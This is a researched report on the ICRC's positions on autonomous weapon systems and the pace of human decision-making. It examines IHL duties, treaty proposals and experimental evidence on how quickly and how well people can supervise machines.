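# Matching autonomous weapon systems to the pace of human decision-making: what the ICRC asks and whether armed forces can do it

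## Autonomous weapons, the law of attack and the time a decision takes

An autonomous weapon system selects and strikes targets based on sensor input, without human intervention after a person activates it. Navies have used sea mines, a crude form of autonomous weapon, for more than a century, and many warships now carry systems that can shoot down incoming missiles by themselves. The law of armed conflict developed around people who look at a target, judge it and then attack. Weapons that fire within seconds, or strike days after anyone last looked, do not fit that sequence easily, and governments have debated how to respond since the 2010s.

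The definition comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral and independent humanitarian organisation founded in 1863 to protect and assist the victims of armed conflict. Its work led to the Geneva Conventions, and it still promotes international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, including whom and what a force may attack. Only states can make that law, by agreeing treaties and through practice that they accept as binding. Governments were therefore free to decline when the ICRC suggested in 2019 that military AI may need to work at "human speed", and when it later called for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The ICRC's 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, gives its interpretation of the existing rules.

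### What happens after activation

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it can strike without further human action. Its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, weight, sound or a radar signal. The weapon compares the reading with a target profile, a generalised sensor pattern such as the radar signature of one type of vehicle, and a match triggers the strike. As Davison writes in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, an explainer for the ICRC, "It is the vehicle or the victim that triggers the strike, not the user." The person who activated the weapon may know the profile well but does not know which object will match it, or exactly when and where.

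A contact mine is about the simplest case. It explodes when a hull touches it, which may happen an hour or a year after a crew lays it, and the hull may belong to a merchant ship. The human judgement behind the strike can therefore be badly out of date. States addressed this problem as early as 1907, when they agreed rules that included a requirement that such mines become harmless once the user loses control of them. A warship's missile defence has the opposite problem, because there may be no time for a fresh judgement. Once the crew has switched on an automatic mode and the radar picks up a fast object heading for the ship, the system may fire before anyone on board has made sense of the alarm.

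Neither weapon needs artificial intelligence. The ICRC notes in its public guidance that air defences generally run on simple, rule-based software. A weapon can also have some automation in its targeting without counting as autonomous. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) cites a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which found 154 weapon systems with autonomy in some aspect of targeting. Only 49 of them met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. Another 50 used automatic target recognition only to advise a human operator.

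A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because, as the ICRC explains, it needs an operator to select the target and fire, even if it flies on autopilot for hours. A missile that homes on a target a person chose also falls outside, even if it steers itself for the last part of its flight. The person picked that specific ship or tank, at that time and place, and the flight only delays the strike.

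A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person, who then decides. The ICRC does not class it as an autonomous weapon as long as a person makes the decision, but warns that people short of time may approve recommendations without scrutinising them. The definition does not specify how much thought the person must give the decision, so an officer who studies a recommended target for an hour and one who approves it at a glance are both formally using decision support.

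These boundaries separate functions, and one machine can have several. Engineers could add autonomous targeting to almost any weapon, so a drone that an operator aims today may later have a mode in which it finds its own targets. Some governments also doubt that a definition based on selecting and attacking targets is the right starting point. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) quotes the United Kingdom's view that human control comes from many safeguards across a weapon's development and use, and that focusing on one or two functions is unlikely to secure it.

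### Three duties that call for judgement

The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC also regards these rules as customary law, which binds states that have not joined the treaty.

The rule of **distinction** requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. A tank or a warship is a military objective by its nature and usually remains one. Most other objects become military objectives only through their location, purpose or use. The ICRC points out that if an army requisitions a civilian vehicle to carry soldiers to the front, the vehicle is a lawful target while it is used that way. People can change status even faster. A soldier who surrenders, or is left defenceless by a wound, may gain protection within seconds, and the signs can be hard to read. Some states take a white flag to mean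 surrender, while others take it as an offer to talk. Motive can also matter. A civilian who steals weapons from a base for personal gain keeps civilian protection, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses it during the theft.

**Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The two have no common unit, and both change with time. For example, an attack on a street may endanger fewer civilians at night, when the street is empty, and destroying a bridge brings less military advantage once the enemy's army has crossed it.

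**Precautions in attack** are the practical duties to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful. Most of these duties require only what is feasible, meaning what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations. The timing of an attack can also be a precaution. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, recalls that the Allies in the Second World War bombed factories in occupied countries at times when the workers were away.

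### The duty to cancel or suspend

The last of these precautions makes time a legal matter. Article 57 of the Protocol obliges the attacker to call off or suspend an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the civilian harm would be excessive or that the target is not military. Quéguiner, an ICRC legal adviser writing in a personal capacity, reads this as binding the pilot and the tank driver as well as the planner, because those who carry out an attack often see what the planners could not. If a tank driver notices a crowd of fleeing civilians sheltering under the bridge he has orders to destroy, he must at least hold his fire while they leave or he seeks confirmation of the order. If time has passed between the decision and the attack, someone must update the information.

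In two cases during NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia, people had time to look, reconsider an attack and change its outcome. On 14 April, NATO aircraft had already struck a convoy several times when planners began to doubt that the vehicles were military. They sent in a slower aircraft to look, suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes, learned that the convoy was partly civilian and called off the attacks. Quéguiner adds that the doubts should have come before the first strikes. In the other case, a pilot who had already launched a weapon at a radar site noticed a church close by and steered the weapon into some woods.

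That interval can be too short even when no autonomous weapon is involved. Quéguiner describes "emerging targets", which appear suddenly and leave no time for the usual procedure, so the attacker relies on a quicker analysis with criteria fixed in advance. According to the Human Rights Watch study of the 2003 Iraq war that he draws on, the American process for estimating civilian harm usually worked fairly well for planned strikes but much less well for emerging targets.

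The duty has physical limits. A gunner cannot recall a shell, and Jensen, an American law professor, accepts that some attacks cannot be cancelled once launched. The ICRC accepts that attackers need only take feasible precautions, but it does not accept the speed of a weapon the attacker chose as an excuse. It says the rules on precautions "may" require an attacker to use another weapon or method if that is feasible and would let a person step in to prevent civilian harm. The "may" is necessary because a ship with a missile closing on it may have no slower weapon that works.

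Lawyers disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC says it begins at activation, because that is the last point at which a person can make the legal assessment. On this view, whoever activates the weapon must be satisfied in advance that every strike it might make will be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. A commander can perhaps do that for an hour over open sea, but it is hard to see how anyone could do it for a week in a city.

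Jensen denies the assumption behind all this, that the judgement has to be human. He reads Article 57 as requiring an analysis without specifying who or what performs it, so a machine that could apply the rules as well as a person would satisfy the law. He cites a US official's statement in 2019 that human control "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". In reply, the ICRC points out that the treaty addresses some precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and that states and armed groups can act only through people. Jensen takes the treaty's phrase to cover everyone from the senior commander to the reviewers who cleared the weapon, so he sees no gap in responsibility.

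Jensen has a point about ordinary practice. In a scenario he borrows from the scholar Merel Ekelhof, a fighter pilot in bad weather releases a bomb on a target that he cannot see and whose lawfulness others have checked. Most of the human judgement in that attack came earlier and from other people. Still, those people assessed a particular target, which the user of an autonomous weapon cannot do. Jensen also holds that an autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, based on evidence it receives from outside or gathers itself. He and the ICRC therefore both require a working way to stop an attack, but they disagree about whether a person must be the one who uses it. The law gives a reason to hold weapons to a human pace only if the ICRC is right that a person must.

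### Approving, supervising and setting limits

Armed forces can place a person in the process in three ways, which differ in what happens if that person does nothing.

| Arrangement | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Authorises each strike | The weapon does not fire |
| Human supervision | Watches and can stop the weapon | The weapon fires |
| Limits set beforehand | Fixes targets, area and duration before activation | The weapon fires within those limits |

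A weapon that needs human approval to fire falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, even if it searches for targets automatically. In 2019, the ICRC described "sentry" weapons on some countries' borders that detect and select people automatically but fire only on a human command. When time is short, the operator may miss a real threat or approve an attack without checking.

Under human supervision, which engineers call "human on the loop", the weapon acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A distracted or confused supervisor therefore lets a mistaken strike go ahead. The ICRC reported in 2025 that almost all autonomous weapons in military use were supervised this way.

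When nobody can watch the weapon or react in time, the only controls left are limits set beforehand. These may cover the type of target, the area, the duration, the number of strikes and whether civilians are likely to be near. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* summarises a 2020 report by the ICRC and SIPRI, which counts restrictions on the type of target among the controls on a weapon's "parameters of use" and recommends combining these with other kinds of control. Forces do this in practice. For example, a ship's crew may supervise its missile defence and also restrict the automatic mode to fast objects in one sector of the sky.

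### Time available and time needed

The ICRC wrote in 2019 that a supervisor must have situational awareness, enough time to intervene and a means to do so, such as a communication link or a physical control. The time needed depends on two intervals.

Time available is the interval between the first usable warning or proposal and the last moment at which a decision can still take effect. Time needed is how long a person needs to notice, understand, judge and act, including any delay in the communication link. A person can decide on a strike only if the time available is longer than the time needed. If it is shorter, even a trained operator with a stop button cannot change the outcome.

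Suppose a bank texts a customer that an unusual payment will leave her account in one minute unless she replies. The time available runs from the arrival of the text to the last moment a reply can still stop the payment. In that minute she has to hear the phone, read the message, work out whether she made the payment and type an answer, which then has to reach the bank. She will probably manage if the phone is in her hand, but if she is driving she will not, and the money will go even though the bank gave her a veto. The bank could lengthen the time available by holding the payment for an hour, or shorten the time needed by naming the shop in the message.

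Meeting the condition does not guarantee a good decision. She may have the full hour and still not recognise the shop's name, or she may assume that the bank's software is right. The ICRC calls human supervision "not a panacea" for similar reasons. Experiments are needed to find out how long trained operators take to decide.

Comparing the two intervals also does not show when a judgement is out of date. Suppose the same customer set up a standing order for her rent and then moved house. The order was right when she made it, but it keeps paying her old landlord every month. Reacting quickly does not help her, because nothing prompts her to check. A mine in a shipping lane poses the same problem, as does any weapon that searches for targets long after its user last had news of the area. For such weapons, the ICRC relies on limits on duration and area and, where nobody can switch the weapon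 off in time, on a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself.

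## What the ICRC has asked for since 2019

The ICRC introduced the idea of "human speed" in one hedged sentence and has never turned it into a rule. It has since called for bans on some autonomous weapons and limits on the rest. Several of those demands also concern time, and they are much firmer than the sentence about speed.

### The sentence of June 2019

The sentence comes from section 5.1 of the ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2019), which covers military AI in general, from cyber operations to detention. The ICRC starts from the fact that people and machines work at different speeds. Because people are the legal and moral agents in war, it says, the tools they fight with "must" allow them to meet their obligations. Systems used in decision-making therefore "may need" to "inform decision-making at 'human speed'" and not at "machine speed", at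 which nobody can intervene.

The ICRC says that combatants "must" be able to make the judgements the law requires of them, but only that this "may" take a slower pace. It does not define human speed or give a figure in seconds or minutes. The word "inform" also limits the sentence to decision-support software, which can still calculate quickly. In the same paper, the ICRC accepts that faster collection and analysis of information may help people make better decisions and reduce the risk to civilians.

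The ICRC repeats the sentence in its conclusions, but applies it to "AI-enabled physical and digital systems" that put lives at risk, a category broad enough to include weapons. It adds that these considerations "may ultimately lead to constraints" on design and use. When the ICRC republished *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* in its journal, the International Review of the Red Cross, it updated other passages but kept the hedged wording in both places.

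Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC's delegation for the Pacific, applied the phrase directly to autonomous weapons in her article for Grounded Curiosity. She also hedged, writing that autonomous systems "may need to be designed and used at human speed". She reasons that because the law requires judgements about a particular attack, control must lie mainly with the user at the time of use, and human input at earlier stages cannot replace it. The United Kingdom gives those earlier stages much more weight, because it holds that control comes from many safeguards across a weapon's development and use.

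In decision support, "human speed" means a pace slow enough to give the person deciding more time to think. An autonomous weapon attacks without waiting for a person to decide, so for weapons the phrase can only mean a pace at which a supervisor could notice a mistake and stop the strike.

### Slowing down on purpose

Two ICRC advisers, one military and one legal, make the fullest case for a slower pace in *Algorithms of war* (Stewart and Hinds, 2023). They defend tactical patience, the military practice of delaying a strike to learn more. They are writing about decision-support systems, and they respond to a common argument for them, that if software gets through the slow steps quickly, the commander has more time to be patient at the end.

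Stewart and Hinds reply that some information takes time to gather, however fast the software is. Before a strike, analysts may study the "pattern of life" around a target, meaning who is there, in what numbers and on what schedule. Observing a day's routine takes a day. Old recordings are little help if routines have changed since, as they had in Kabul in August 2021, when a drone strike during the evacuation killed ten civilians.

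They also argue that people come to understand a situation by planning for it. An officer who receives a finished plan from software has not worked through the alternatives and will probably understand the situation less well. Extra time can create alternatives, because other units can move into position and the commander may find a way to avoid using force. It also gives attackers time to issue warnings and civilians time to take shelter or leave.

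This is plausible, but Stewart and Hinds rely on military guidance and examples, not on measurements of how much decisions improve with extra time. Doctrine they quote recommends careful planning "if time is available and there is no advantage to acting more quickly". Against a capable enemy, there often is such an advantage. They also do not show that software can never free up time. If it saves an analyst an hour, her commander can have her either spend that hour watching the target or move on to the next one.

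In April 2025, the ICRC formally recommended that armed forces "consider how to maintain long-employed practices such as tactical patience". Maintaining them "may involve" deliberately slowing down at certain points in planning and decision-making, to leave time for deliberation. This is number 15 of 16 "preliminary" recommendations on decision-support systems in an annex to the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence in the military domain*.

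Other recommendations in the annex are much firmer than the one on pace, which is advisory. Users "must" assess information from all sources reasonably available, and decision-support systems "must not" supply target profiles directly to weapons that attack people autonomously. The ICRC's public guidance from 2026 is further evidence that tactical patience is not a central demand. The ICRC picks out six groups of key measures from the 16 recommendations, including testing, user training and reviews after operations, but not tactical patience.

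### The call for binding rules

From 2015 the ICRC urged states to agree on limits on autonomous weapons, but left open whether these should be law, policy standards or shared practice. In May 2021, the ICRC (2021) called for new legally binding rules. They would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained, as well as those that target people. Other autonomous weapons would face limits on their targets, on the duration, area and scale of their use, and on the situations in which forces may use them. The rules would also require effective human supervision and "timely intervention and deactivation", which is the closest they come to addressing the pace of human decision-making.

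Maurer, the ICRC's president at the time, presented the position to governments in *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*. He asked them to imagine a weapon that mistakes civilian buses for troop transports and starts striking buses over a wide area, while its user cannot switch it off. He acknowledged that it was "for States to decide whether to adopt new rules".

In March 2024, the ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* suggested wording for a treaty. Users would have to be able to supervise the weapon and intervene in time "to the maximum extent feasible", a qualification missing from the 2021 recommendations. A weapon that does not allow timely intervention would need a mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself, and a backup that makes it inoperable, for example when its battery runs out. Together, these would stop it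 working as an autonomous weapon once it no longer served the military purpose for which it was launched.

The ICRC took this fallback from Amended Protocol II, a set of rules on mines that states adopted in 1996. The protocol is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty through which states restrict particular weapons. Self-destruction suits mines well because their main danger is that they remain long after the fighting has moved on. It does little to stop a weapon from firing at the wrong target two seconds after detecting it, because the weapon is still serving its purpose then.

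Under the proposed treaty, forces could therefore still use a weapon when a person could not feasibly intervene in time, provided that it had the required self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and kept within the other limits. This fits the aim in the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which is "not to ban all autonomous weapons" but to prevent the use of the most unacceptable ones.

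The ICRC was still not asking for a rule on speed in August 2026. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports the group's draft provisions on human judgement and control and proposes adding a ban on weapons triggered by the presence of people and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states agreed in November to develop an instrument within two years but gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, which the ICRC said it "regrets".

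### Why the judgement must cover every strike

The ICRC sets out the legal reasoning behind its demands most fully in the position paper it published in October 2025 and later reissued with an executive summary. The argument depends on the meaning of "attack". Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence, and most of the rules on targeting apply to attacks. A strike by an autonomous weapon is clearly an act of violence, but it is less clear whether a weapon that strikes five targets has carried out one attack or five.

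The ICRC counts each time the weapon selects and strikes a target as a separate attack. It considers all of these attacks to begin when a person activates the weapon, the last point at which a person can assess them. In support, it points out that the 1996 mine rules impose several of the duties that usually apply to attacks at the time a soldier lays the mine.

States have tied legal duties to the moment a person lays a mine. But they did so by agreeing special rules for mines, so the comparison with mines does not prove that general law already treats every autonomous weapon the same way.

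If the ICRC is right, the user has to judge "any and all possible strikes" in advance, and how hard that is depends on the target profile. If enemy soldiers are using ordinary utility trucks, a weapon that targets trucks of that shape may strike one full of fleeing civilians, or one that was carrying soldiers when the user activated the weapon but has since returned to civilian work. An enemy submarine is a much safer target profile, because a merchant ship is unlikely to match it and the submarine will still be a military objective hours later.

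Proportionality makes the task harder, because the user has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage for strikes whose time and place she does not know. She can count the advantage of the wider operation if the strikes are closely related, for example when she launches several weapons against the radars of one air-defence system. Otherwise, the advantage of each possible strike has to justify the harm that strike would cause.

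The ICRC concludes that a person can make this assessment only if strict limits reduce the number of possible outcomes. It therefore sees limits on targets, area and duration partly as a consequence of existing law. After activating the weapon, the user must keep collecting information during the attack as far as feasible, and the ICRC says that instructions given in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own. In its view, the attack has already begun once the weapon is activated, so the duty to cancel or suspend it applies for as long as the weapon is active.

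### Weapons too fast to stop

The ICRC does not accept a weapon's speed as an excuse for omitting precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon or method, such as a warning to civilians or human intervention before the strike. If these precautions would reduce civilian harm, the rules "may require" the attacker to choose a weapon that allows them.

By the same reasoning, when the choice is between two autonomous weapons, the law may in some circumstances require the one that its user can quickly deactivate. The ICRC says that a sensor-based fuse or a self-deactivation mechanism does not by itself fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions.

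How much this duty demands depends on the alternatives available and the civilians at risk, and no particular speed triggers it. On the open sea with no civilians nearby, slowing down a ship's missile defence would protect no civilians and might get the crew killed. But if an army is attacking vehicles on a road that civilians also use, and it has remotely piloted drones that could do the job, it would need a good reason to send autonomous munitions that nobody can stop. The enemy might be jamming the drones' radio links, for instance, and the law allows the army to take that into account.

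### Two timing problems

The ICRC reads the law as requiring the user to judge the possible strikes before activating the weapon, and to stop the attack if one later proves unlawful. The user has no chance to stop a weapon that strikes too soon after detecting a target, and her earlier judgement may no longer be correct if the weapon strikes long after activation.

In the background paper to its 2021 position, the ICRC warned that a change in circumstances could invalidate the user's judgement, especially if the weapon operates for a long time, covers a large area or can strike many times. It also warned that increasing speed and scale would leave operators less able to make sense of information, deliberate and act in time.

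A single weapon can have both problems. Suppose a munition searches an area for six hours and then strikes three seconds after it finds a match. Slowing its final approach to a minute would give a supervisor with a current view of the target a chance to stop it. Without that view, the strike would still rest on a judgement made six hours earlier. Limiting the search to half an hour would keep that judgement more current, but the supervisor would still have only three seconds to react.

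Matching weapons to the pace of human decisions therefore addresses only part of the ICRC's concerns. A slow weapon can be more dangerous than a fast one if it stays active for days and nobody checks on it. This helps explain why the ICRC gives so much attention in its treaty proposals to how long a weapon operates, the area it covers, and the kinds of targets whose legal status is unlikely to change.

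### Law, proposals and advice

Some of the ICRC's demands restate existing legal duties, and others are rules that it wants states to adopt. Its texts can use "must" for either.

| Demand | Legal status |
|---|---|
| People judge whether an attack is lawful | Existing law, according to the ICRC |
| The user's judgement at activation covers every possible strike | Existing law, according to the ICRC, though views differ on when an attack begins |
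| The attacker uses a weapon that a person can stop, where this is feasible and would reduce civilian harm | Existing law may require it, according to the ICRC |
| States ban unpredictable and anti-personnel autonomous weapons and limit the rest | Proposed treaty rules, based partly on existing law |
| Users can supervise and intervene in time "to the maximum extent feasible", with self-destruction or self-neutralisation as the fallback | Proposed treaty rule, which the ICRC also links to the existing duty to cancel or suspend attacks |
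| Armed forces preserve tactical patience when using decision support | Advice |
| Systems work at human speed | A suggestion about what human judgement may require |

The line between existing law and the ICRC's proposals is not always sharp. For example, the ICRC says in its legal analysis that designers need to make it possible for users to intervene in time to cancel or suspend attacks. Its list of proposed treaty rules includes the same demand, with the qualification about feasibility. The ICRC also says that a rigorous legal review of a new weapon should already lead to many of the limits it proposes.

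The ICRC says a treaty is needed because states disagree about what existing law requires, and because that law leaves some humanitarian and ethical questions unanswered. A treaty could settle some of the disagreements and add new protections.

### Does the law set a pace?

An opponent of the ICRC's position can argue that IHL does not limit how quickly decisions can be made. None of the rules the ICRC cites sets a minimum time for deliberation, and a soldier who returns fire within half a second may be acting lawfully. Precautions must be feasible, and the ICRC accepts that feasibility includes military considerations. Protecting a crew from an incoming missile is clearly one.

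This argument is stronger because the ICRC conceded in 2024 that the law does not "necessarily demand direct human control over the weapon system itself at all stages". If a commander has limited a weapon so well that every possible strike will be lawful, it is hard to see what legal purpose a slower pace would serve.

The ICRC answers that the law still requires human control over the weapon's effects in a specific attack, and that speed can take that control away. If civilians may enter the area and only a supervisor could notice them, the user may have no way to limit the harm from a weapon that acts too fast to be stopped. The soldier who returns fire has also chosen a particular target, however quickly, while the user of an autonomous weapon has not. Limits set in advance or supervision after activation therefore have to make up for what she does not know.

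This is a good answer to the claim that speed has no legal significance. It does not establish a general duty to fight at human speed, and the ICRC does not claim one. The ICRC's argument is most persuasive where civilians are at risk and the attacker could have used a weapon that a person can stop. Even then, a slower weapon would reduce civilian harm only if a supervisor given the extra time would probably recognise a mistake and act on it.

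## Experiments on people supervising machines under time pressure

In experiments, people needed about 0.6 seconds to recognise a gun in a picture and press a button, about three seconds to take back control of a self-driving car, and about 19 minutes to plan an air operation. The time a supervisor needs to stop a mistaken strike therefore depends on what she has to work out first. Because she can respond in time and still be wrong, researchers have also measured how often people accept a machine's mistakes.

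### Why deadlines cause mistakes

Psychologists often describe a quick choice as a process of collecting evidence. A person looking at a scene gathers information bit by bit, some of it misleading, and chooses between two answers once the evidence favors one by a certain amount, called the threshold. A high threshold makes decisions slower but more accurate, because misleading information has time to cancel out. A deadline pushes people to lower the threshold, which leaves more of their decisions to chance.

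In *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson (2017) fitted a model of this kind to four sets of data. Participants saw a person holding an object and pressed "Shoot" for a gun or "Don't Shoot" for something harmless, such as a phone. The model's four parameters are the average strength of the incoming evidence (the drift rate), the amount of evidence a person needs to decide (the threshold separation), any initial leaning towards one answer, and the time spent on seeing the picture and moving a finger.

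The estimated threshold separation was 1.36 when participants had 850 milliseconds to respond, 1.10 when they had 750, and 1.04 and 0.99 in the two studies that allowed 630. Different people took part in each study, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference, but Pleskac and colleagues had predicted this order.

The model also shows how much accuracy a lower threshold costs. For someone with no initial leaning, and with the noise in the evidence set to the standard value of 1, a drift rate δ and a threshold separation α give:

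- Error rate = 1 / (1 + e^(δα))
- Mean decision time = (α / 2δ) × tanh(δα / 2)

Here tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. With a drift rate of 2, chosen only for illustration, lowering the threshold separation from 1.36 to 1.04 cuts the mean decision time from 0.30 to 0.20 seconds but nearly doubles the error rate, from about 6% to 11%.

If nothing in the scene distinguishes the two answers, the drift rate is zero and the error rate is 50% at any threshold, so taking longer to decide does not reduce errors.

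*Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* describes an experiment in which people under more time pressure were less accurate even when they spent the same amount of time deciding. This may be because people require less evidence for a decision as a deadline approaches. Karşılar, Simen and colleagues (2014) explain in *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* that this is the best strategy when a late answer earns nothing, although the decisions made closest to the deadline then rest on the least evidence.

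The same pattern appears in a task closer to supervision. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* reports that participants answered correctly 90.4% of the time under low time pressure and 83.7% under high pressure. Most of the extra mistakes were missed targets rather than false alarms. A supervisor who missed signs of civilians in this way would let the strike go ahead.

### How long people take

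The largest body of data on people taking over from machines comes from driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, almost all of them in simulators. The studies measured the time from a warning, or a visible hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Driving researchers call this the "take-over time", which corresponds to the time needed. They call the time the car allows the "time budget", which corresponds to the time available.

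Average response times in these studies ranged from 0.87 seconds, when people had to brake for a bright red stop sign, to 19.8 seconds, when the car gave a 60-second countdown. An earlier review of 25 studies by Eriksson and Stanton, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found an average of about three seconds. Drivers were slower when holding a device or looking away from the road. They were faster when the warning was a sound or a vibration, and when they had already taken over in the same experiment.

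Drivers also took longer to respond when they had more time. In the earlier review, they took an average of 1.14 seconds with a three-second budget and 3.04 seconds with a seven-second budget. A fast response under a short deadline is therefore poor evidence that the person needed no more time.

Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that the analysis covered how fast drivers took over, not how well, and that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the average times suggest. A weapon that gave supervisors only the average time would be too fast for many of them. For cars, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) proposes predicting how long the driver will take and adding a buffer, which would be a sensible rule for weapons too.

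Judging an attack is harder than seeing an obstacle and braking, so the driving figures are best read as a minimum. A supervisor may have to work out whether a vehicle is military, who is near it and whether the weapon is targeting the same vehicle she is looking at.

Seven seconds appears repeatedly in this research, mostly as a limit that researchers chose. It is a widely cited time limit for drivers, although ten seconds is adequate according to one review that Zhang and colleagues discuss. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants watched a drone get into difficulty and then had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject all the options. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave people seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft. These studies do not establish that seven seconds is enough to judge whether a strike is lawful.

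In autumn 2025 the US Air Force gave military personnel from three countries and AI tools from six companies the same problems, such as planning an airstrike or protecting a drifting ship. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), people took about 19 minutes to produce their plans, and 48% of the plans were viable. The AI tools were up to 90% faster, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable.

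| Task | Time | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a gun in a picture and respond | About 0.6 seconds | Measured, with a 0.75-second limit |
| Take back control of a car | About 3 seconds | Average of earlier studies |
| Choose an action for a drone in difficulty | Up to 7 seconds | Limit set by researchers |
| Identify an aircraft from its shape | 7 or 10 seconds | Limit set by researchers |
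| Plan an air operation | About 19 minutes | Measured |

The Air Force result counts against assuming that slower human work is better. But the organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put the participants under stress, and people forgot or misremembered parts of a briefing of about 20 pages. The company with the best tool had reformatted the whole briefing for its software beforehand. The evaluators were also judging whether the plans would work tactically, which is different from judging whether an attack would cause excessive civilian harm.

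### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Writers on military AI have worried mostly about automation bias, but the newest experiments with military participants found less of it than those writers expected.

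The largest of these experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a close replica of a decision-support system used in targeting. The abstract of the resulting article, *Black Box Warfare*, reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage (reproduced in Schneier on Security, *AI for Military Support*, 2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, adds in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. This difference disappeared when the information was more detailed.

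This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically defer to a machine. It does not show that they catch its mistakes, because approving fewer of its strikes helps only if the rejected strikes were mistakes. Shereshevsky urges caution about a single study. The effects he describes also concern who supplied the information and how detailed it was, not how long people had to decide.

Kahn and colleagues measured the mistakes of 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in 2025 and compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The comparison group came from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, from a supposed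 AI or human analyst and could change their answer.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds, against 9.0% for the public. These figures understate the problem because they include rounds in which the advice was correct. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets switched to a wrong answer in 8.3% of rounds, or about one in twelve, and the public in 18.2%.

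Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure is doubtful. They say the analysis covers advice that contradicted a participant's first answer. But 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions provided AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have included advice, whether or not it contradicted the first answer. The analysis covers 516 rounds, so it probably includes many in which the cadet already agreed with the correct advice and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

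Australian trainee officers relied even less on the machine. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, had 81 of them operate a simulated remote gun. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a person who might be a threat. Some clips carried labels like those an AI would add, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels significantly changed the trainees' decisions. The trainees had been told that the labels could be wrong, and they could usually see for themselves what the person was holding.

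The results were very different when people could not check the machine's advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people a series of eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants said which mark it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, barely better than guessing.

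The best explanation for the contrast is that the Australians had more evidence of their own. They could look at the object, while Holbrook's participants had only a memory of an image that had flashed past. In Holbrook's experiment, people who gave in to the robot had been less confident in their first answer (49 on a scale of 100) than those who resisted (66). This is a bad sign for supervising fast weapons, because a supervisor who has two seconds and sees only the weapon's own sensor picture has little independent evidence for disagreeing with it.

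Replacing a machine adviser with a human one may not make decisions safer or more stable. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant, then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imagined war. The assistant advised minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing more civilians. Almost half of the cadets changed their answer, 20 of 41 with the robot and 10 of 21 with the human. When the assistant then gave the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 changed again.

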